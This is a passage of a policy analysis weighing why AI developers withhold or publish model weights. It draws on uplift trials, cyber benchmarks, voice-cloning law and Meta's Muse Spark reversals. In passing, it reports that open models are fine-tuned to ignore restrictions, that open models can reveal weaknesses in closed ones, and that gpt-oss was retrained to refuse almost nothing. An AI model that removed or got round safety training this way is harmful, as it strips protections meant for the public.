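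The first reading fits the laboratory results better, but those results give little reason for confidence about newer models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with what is already available.

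A better trial of restraint would have three groups attempt the same task: one with only the internet, one with the best open model, and one with the closed model in the form that attackers would have after publication. The difference between the last two groups would estimate what withholding prevents. It would need many participants, because success is rare. Suppose 5% of people succeeded with the open model and 10% with the closed one. At the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

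n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

That is more than five times the size of each group in Hong's trial and 43 times the size of Reflection's. If a closed model doubled the number of successful novices, neither trial would be likely to detect it.

Reflection's method also leaves out the cumulative harm from a series of releases. The company rated Beam's risk as "Limited" partly because Beam did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.

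### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the leading open and closed models can perform almost equally well. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on a benchmark of multi-step security work. Under the standard step limit, the best open and closed models were indistinguishable. When the researchers relaxed the limit, some open models that had run out of steps improved, and two of them got the highest scores, though by margins too small to establish a ranking.

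Withholding a closed model would not have kept that ability from attackers. But the benchmark tests only one kind of task, and a model that matches its competitors on it may be worse at breaking into a well-defended network. The benchmark also does not measure how many attacks occurred.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update on safeguards, cites analyses that found many versions of open models trained to perform harmful tasks or ignore restrictions. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If so, publishing one model could weaken the safeguards on others, a harm that comparing only the models' abilities would miss.

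Open models can also help defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that AI could let organisations check their own defences when they cannot afford penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. A company that provides only hosted access can refuse attackers, but it also decides which defenders may use the model. The net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of open models, which cannot be determined from this argument alone.

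### The costs of withholding

If an open equivalent makes withholding useless against criminals, it also reduces the harm that withholding does to everyone else. A person who has lost their speech can use an open voice cloner to give a communication device a voice like their old one. They may still need someone to install it, and a poor match matters more to someone who will use the voice every day than to a fraudster who needs it for one call. The study of accents suggests that people with strong accents might get a voice that is easier to understand but sounds less like their own. Withholding a model that did better would still harm them.

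Some researchers don't need the weights. Barrington's team generated about 7,000 clips through ElevenLabs' API, enough for a large listening study. Microsoft offered no hosted version of VALL-E 2, so nobody outside the company could run the same experiment on it. Hosted access to text models does not let researchers examine or retrain the weights themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could significantly hinder open science or concentrate power, while publishing others could enable acute misuse.

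The effect of withholding on detection work is harder to assess. Software that recognises synthetic speech generally works best on the kinds of audio it was trained on, so detection researchers need many samples from each voice model, not just the few demonstration clips on a company's website. This lack of samples does the public little harm while the model stays private, because nobody outside the company can use it for fraud. But if the weights leaked, criminals could start using them before outside researchers had built a detector. The model's developer could reduce that risk by giving researchers a large set of generated recordings without sharing the model.

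## Which explanations fit the cases

Claude, VALL-E and Voice Engine are useful cases because their developers kept the weights closed, but that also limits what they can show. Studying only developers that kept weights closed reveals what they had in common, but not which of those things mattered. Researchers call this problem selection on the outcome. Suppose ten companies withheld a model and all ten had asked lawyers for advice. The advice would not explain their decision if ten companies that published their models had asked lawyers too, but a study of only the first ten would miss this.

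A feature shared by the closed cases supports an explanation only if it was missing, or at least rarer, where developers published. Four cases allow this comparison. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after withholding it for almost nine months, and in 2025 it released gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed. Microsoft published VibeVoice and then withdrew much of it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, switched to a closed model in April 2026 and started publishing weights again that August.

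Four contrasts are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, because they come from three companies that withheld other models. Comparing two decisions by the same company still helps, because much about the company stays the same.

### Six explanations and what they predict

- Income from hosted access: developers withhold the models they sell and are readier to publish the ones they don't.
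- A remaining lead in quality: developers withhold a model while it is clearly better than the open ones, and publish it once the lead has gone.
- Written safety and security commitments: developers withhold models that cross a threshold in their own policy and may publish the rest.
- Legal and reputational exposure over people's voices: developers are more careful with voice cloners than with other models.
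- A product that captures the value without a release: developers withhold a model when they can earn from the same ability through hosted access or another product.
- No competitor gaining from the restraint: developers withhold a model only while this costs them no ground.

In the table, "yes" means the condition favouring restraint was present. The entries describe the period after comparable open models appeared, though the newest Claude and OpenAI models do not yet have a full open equivalent.

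| Model | Weights | Developer sold access to it | Clear lead over open models | Own policy stood in the way | Copies real voices | Paid product for the same need | Competitors gained little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest Claude models | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 2, since retirement | Closed | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's best text models | Closed | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | No |
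| DALL-E 2 | Closed | Yes | Slight at first | No | No | Yes | No |
| Voice Engine | Closed | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| VALL-E 2 | Closed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Voicebox | Closed | No | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| GPT-2 | Published after nine months | No | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| gpt-oss | Published | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| VibeVoice | Published, then partly withdrawn | No | For long recordings | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
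| Muse Spark 1.2 | Published after ten weeks | A little | Probably not | No, according to Meta | No | Yes | No |

Six of the seven closed models and three of the four published ones came from developers with a paid product for the same need, so having such a product does little to separate the two groups. Selling access to the model itself separates them better. Developers did this with four of the seven closed models and, on a small scale, with one of the four published ones.

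### Income, quality and competitors

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that income from hosted models influences whether developers release weights. When OpenAI published GPT-2 in November 2019, it had no product to protect. It opened its API seven months later and has not published the weights of a leading language model since. The gpt-oss models fit this pattern because OpenAI put the much stronger GPT-5 on sale two days after releasing them. However, OpenAI's models also became more capable, so its concern about misuse may have grown along with its sales.

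Income from hosted access does not explain every closed model. Microsoft never sold access to VALL-E 2, Meta never sold access to Voicebox, and Anthropic no longer earns anything from Claude 2.

A lead in quality is closely related to income, since it is much of what customers pay for. In an August 2026 commentary, *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, Siegler observed that OpenAI and Google publish only much less powerful models, months after their best ones. The lead therefore helps explain which models companies publish, but it explains less well whether they publish at all. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed long after better open image models appeared, while Microsoft published VibeVoice when it was ahead of other open models at generating long conversations.

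The idea that developers keep weights closed only while no competitor benefits fits the cases poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI lost business to open models, yet both kept their best weights private. They could compete on price, access or quality instead of releasing them.

Competitors' gains may still matter to a company with less to sell. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, reports that Chinese models took a large share of Hugging Face downloads while the community around Llama stalled. Meta then returned to open weights. OpenAI showed similar thinking before ChatGPT gave it a large business to protect, when Altman wrote an email in October 2022 about releasing a model before Stability AI did.

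### Why some companies gain from cheap models

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other becomes cheaper, as with ink and printers. A company that sells one can gain when the other's price falls, even if it earns nothing from the other. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so cheap models can increase its sales. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, and cheap models can help it recommend posts, help businesses make advertisements and give people more reasons to open its apps.

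A developer deciding whether to publish a model can compare the gains and losses like this:

net gain = gain elsewhere in the business − (access income if closed − access income if published) − cost of misuse

The cost of misuse includes lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and whatever weight the company gives to harm suffered by others. The cost of training does not appear because, as Patience points out, every developer has already spent that money. These invented figures are in billions of dollars a year:

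| Company | Gain elsewhere | Access income if closed | Access income if published | Cost of misuse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of access, before an open equivalent exists | 0.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −5.7 |
| The same seller, once an open equivalent exists | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
| Advertising company that sells little access | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| The same advertising company, once it sells more access | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

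If the seller keeps its model closed, the open equivalent reduces its access income from $10 billion to $6 billion. This puts real pressure on the seller in this example to release its model, because publishing would now cost it less than before. But publishing would still leave it $2.7 billion worse off than keeping the weights closed, so it has good reason to resist.

The advertising company gains $0.6 billion by publishing. If it expected misuse to cost $1 billion instead of $0.2 billion, it would lose $0.2 billion by publishing and should keep the model closed. It should also keep the model closed if its sales of access grew enough, as in the last row. A company like Meta could therefore publish one model and withhold the next without changing its principles.

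Zuckerberg has made part of this argument, maintaining that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue (Fortune, 2025). The Daily Upside suggested in August 2026 that open releases may make more business sense for Meta than for its competitors. Patience said Meta gave up almost no revenue by publishing the small model it released that month, because it was never likely to win much business selling access to a model of that size.

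Meta offers API customers a large discount if they let it train on their requests and the model's answers. It loses this information when people download a model instead, but it also does not have to pay for computing when they run the model on their own hardware.

The economics of complements explains why Meta would want cheap models to exist, but not why Meta should supply them, since it could use the ones that DeepSeek and Moonshot already give away. Zuckerberg offered a possible answer in 2024, when he wrote that Meta must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. A company that publishes its own model can also influence the tools that programmers build around it, but both benefits are smaller when good open models are already available.

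The advertising explanation also does not fit Google, which depends heavily on advertising but keeps its best models closed and publishes only a smaller family called Gemma. Google sells access to models through its cloud business, which may explain why it keeps the best ones closed.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta's policy on text models changed twice, although its main source of income stayed the same:

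| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Gave them to approved researchers, after which they leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published them |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Published them |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept them closed at first |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published them |
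| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Offered hosted access |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Published them |

Zuckerberg had already signaled a change in July 2025. A year after calling open source necessary for a good future with AI, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, Fortune reported. Meta was also rebuilding its AI teams after a poor reception for Llama 4. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) described the result as a closed model, rebuilt over nine months, that broke with Llama.

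News reports disagreed in August about whether Muse Spark would stay closed. *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (Oman Observer, 2026), a republished New York Times article, reported that it would "remain closed". But *Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2026) and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta planned to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer, which the Times article described as a nearly identical open version of Muse Spark, was a much smaller model, with 30 billion weights, that Meta had trained on Muse Spark's outputs.

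Meta kept the promise. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the project behind the widely used AI programming framework PyTorch, identifies the model as version 1.2. The open model had extra safety training, so it is not identical to the hosted one. Meta does not appear to have published the original Muse Spark from April.

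Muse Spark Open also came with more restrictions than Muse Glimmer. Meta had published Glimmer, the small model, under Apache 2.0, but it released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a conditional reversal, which seems right. Few people could run the model at home anyway, since Meta's suggested desktop setup is two Apple computers with about a terabyte of memory between them.

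By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published three days earlier, introduced the company's most capable models to date, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it offered through its API and coding assistant. Meta apparently didn't publish their weights, since it called the older Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. Meta therefore opened Muse Spark 1.2 but, much like OpenAI, now keeps some of its models closed.

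In August, Siegler guessed that if Meta's next flagship matched the best models, the company would keep the model's weights closed and use the model to train a weaker one for release. The guess about the weights fits Muse Wonder so far.

### Why Meta closed and reopened

Meta said it withheld Muse Spark for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April, provides some support for this explanation. Before adding safeguards, Meta judged that the model probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent misuse, and monitoring possible attackers over time, but Meta would not be able to monitor people who had downloaded the weights.

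The same report includes a comparison with unnamed open models on three tests of the obstacles an attacker would face. These are the scores for Muse Spark and the strongest of those open models:

| Test | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

On two of the three tests, an open model was at least as capable as Muse Spark, so Meta could have argued that publishing its model would add little harm in biology. It still treated the model as high risk, which suggests that its written policy had some effect on the assessment.

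That policy partly rules out the futility argument. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only catastrophes that are "net new", meaning that people could not already cause them with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Meta compares against a world that lacks such AI, so a competitor's open model does not make Meta's threshold easier to meet. Anthropic gets a similar effect by suggesting 2023 models as the baseline for part of its policy.

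But Meta's framework allows open releases and describes them as good for transparency. Meta can release a high-risk model, open or closed, once safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower". In October Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds of its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and promised a full evaluation report soon.

It is unclear how far the extra safety training solved the problem Meta found in April. OpenAI's team retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, and someone with Muse Spark's weights might do the same. Meta may have run similar tests or found version 1.2 less dangerous than the first, but its announcement reports only the conclusion that the model has strong safeguards.

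Commercial and political reasons probably contributed more to the return to open weights. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg also wanted the US government to relax restrictions on training data, and publishing a model strengthened his argument that they put American open models at a disadvantage.

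The five days between the closed launch of Muse Spark 1.2 and the promise to open it are weak evidence that Meta suddenly changed its plans. Patience regards the timing as a sign that Meta was reacting to events, and Meta was under pressure. But Zuckerberg had publicly defended open models in July, and Meta would have needed more than five days to train Muse Glimmer and prepare it with five hardware companies. More likely, one part of the company launched a product while another was finishing the new open-weight plan.

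The economics of complements cannot explain these changes by itself, because Meta was an advertising company throughout. It does help explain why reopening cost Meta little, since Meta had begun selling access to Muse Spark only in July and had few sales to lose. If Muse Wonder attracts many paying customers, Meta will have a stronger reason to keep it closed.

Meta has also given its independent board members the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether the company follows them. Patience calls this a meaningful concession from a company its founder controls, but notes that nobody has tested it on a frontier model. The board could block a release that Zuckerberg wanted. It could also make open releases more predictable by turning them into a regular procedure.

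### Written commitments as an upper limit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have written policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic publishes no weights, OpenAI publishes those of weaker models, and Meta published those of a recent flagship. Having a policy therefore does not predict whether a company will publish its weights. It matters more whether the policy covers the model and how the company interprets it.

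These policies seem mainly to set an upper limit on which models the companies can release openly. Anthropic could hardly publish the weights of its newest models without breaking its security commitments, and OpenAI released gpt-oss only after concluding that the model would stay below the company's threshold. Below the limit, the companies can decide for commercial reasons. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, gives no clear reason to withhold the weights of Claude 2.

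No case clearly shows a written commitment stopping a release that a developer would otherwise have found profitable. OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss for more safety tests comes closest, but it lasted only a few weeks. A stronger example would be a company that planned an open release and cancelled it because the model failed the company's own test.

### Copied voices and the law

People can already sue in some circumstances when someone copies their voice. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated voices. Both rules apply to people who use an imitation, and neither makes a developer liable simply for publishing a voice model.

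Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, comes closer. It lets people sue anyone who makes available software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. This could apply to downloadable weights. A developer would probably reply that a model such as F5-TTS is meant for lawful speech, including cloning with consent. That defence would be much weaker for a model trained to imitate one famous singer.

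On 18 June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The act would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Before the vote, Tech Times reported that a platform could be liable for up to $750,000 per work (*NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*, 2026).

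The bill then went to the full Senate, as Siler reported in July in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). It does not appear to have become law by early December. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, argued that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill because it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real harms to privacy, according to *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026).

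Debate about the bill is mostly about platforms that carry fakes. The version senators introduced in 2025 also covered tools, but mainly those designed to copy specific, identified people without permission. Such wording would probably not cover a general voice cloner. Hugging Face might have to take down a fake recording of a singer, or a model built to imitate her, while continuing to host the program used to make the recording.

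The EU's AI Act requires providers of audio-generating systems, including open-source ones, to mark the output as synthetic in a machine-readable form. The Act does not prohibit publishing voice-cloning weights. Kyutai found that users of an open model can switch a watermark off.

These laws do not explain the developers' decisions well. Microsoft withheld VALL-E in January 2023, before the ELVIS Act, and published VibeVoice in August 2025, a year after the Act took effect. Hosted access can also expose a company to lawsuits. Scarlett Johansson's complaint concerned a voice that OpenAI offered in its own product, and a company's records may make such a claim easier to prove.

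Concern about reputation and about victims of voice cloning fits these cases better than concern about any particular law. Meta withheld its speech model Voicebox but released the language model Llama 2 a month later. ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral published speech models without the part needed to add new voices, although Mistral also had a commercial reason. This explanation does not fit VibeVoice or the many voice cloners that other developers published in full.

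### How much support each explanation has

From most to least support, the explanations rank as follows:

1. Income from hosted access fits the leading text models and DALL-E 2, and OpenAI's behaviour changed after it began selling access. It does not explain VALL-E 2, Voicebox or Claude 2.
2. Exposure over people's voices explains why companies that published other models were more careful with voice cloning. Reputation has more support than law, and VibeVoice is the main exception.
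3. A remaining lead explains why companies publish weaker or older models first. It does not explain why many models stay closed after the lead has gone.
4. Written commitments probably limit how dangerous a model a company will publish, but leave most decisions about weaker models open.
5. A paid product for the same need makes restraint cheaper. It was nearly as common among the published models as among the closed ones.
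6. The absence of any gain for competitors has the least support, because Anthropic and OpenAI held while open models were taking some of their business.

If the ranking covered only voice models, the risk developers face over voices would move to first place. Income explains less in those cases because Microsoft and Meta withheld models they had never sold.

The available evidence can't distinguish between some of these explanations. Income from hosted models and safety commitments would both explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models closed. Income and a lead in quality are also hard to tell apart, because customers pay more for a model when nothing as good is available for free.

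Microsoft may have withheld VALL-E 2 because it was concerned about impersonation or because it wanted to protect Azure's paid voice services. Voicebox slightly favors the first explanation, since Meta withheld it without having a similar service to protect. But concern about impersonation could itself come from fear of lawsuits or from care for the victims, and either motive would lead a company to ask speakers for consent and keep the model on its own servers.

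Two explanations for Meta's return to open weights are just as hard to separate. Meta earns most of its money from advertising rather than from access to its models, and those models were behind the best closed ones. Either fact would mean it had little to lose by publishing weights. It would be easier to tell which mattered more if Meta had the leading model and still earned little from access. If it published that model, advertising income would be the better explanation. If it kept the model closed, being behind would look more important, unless the model had also crossed one of Meta's safety thresholds.
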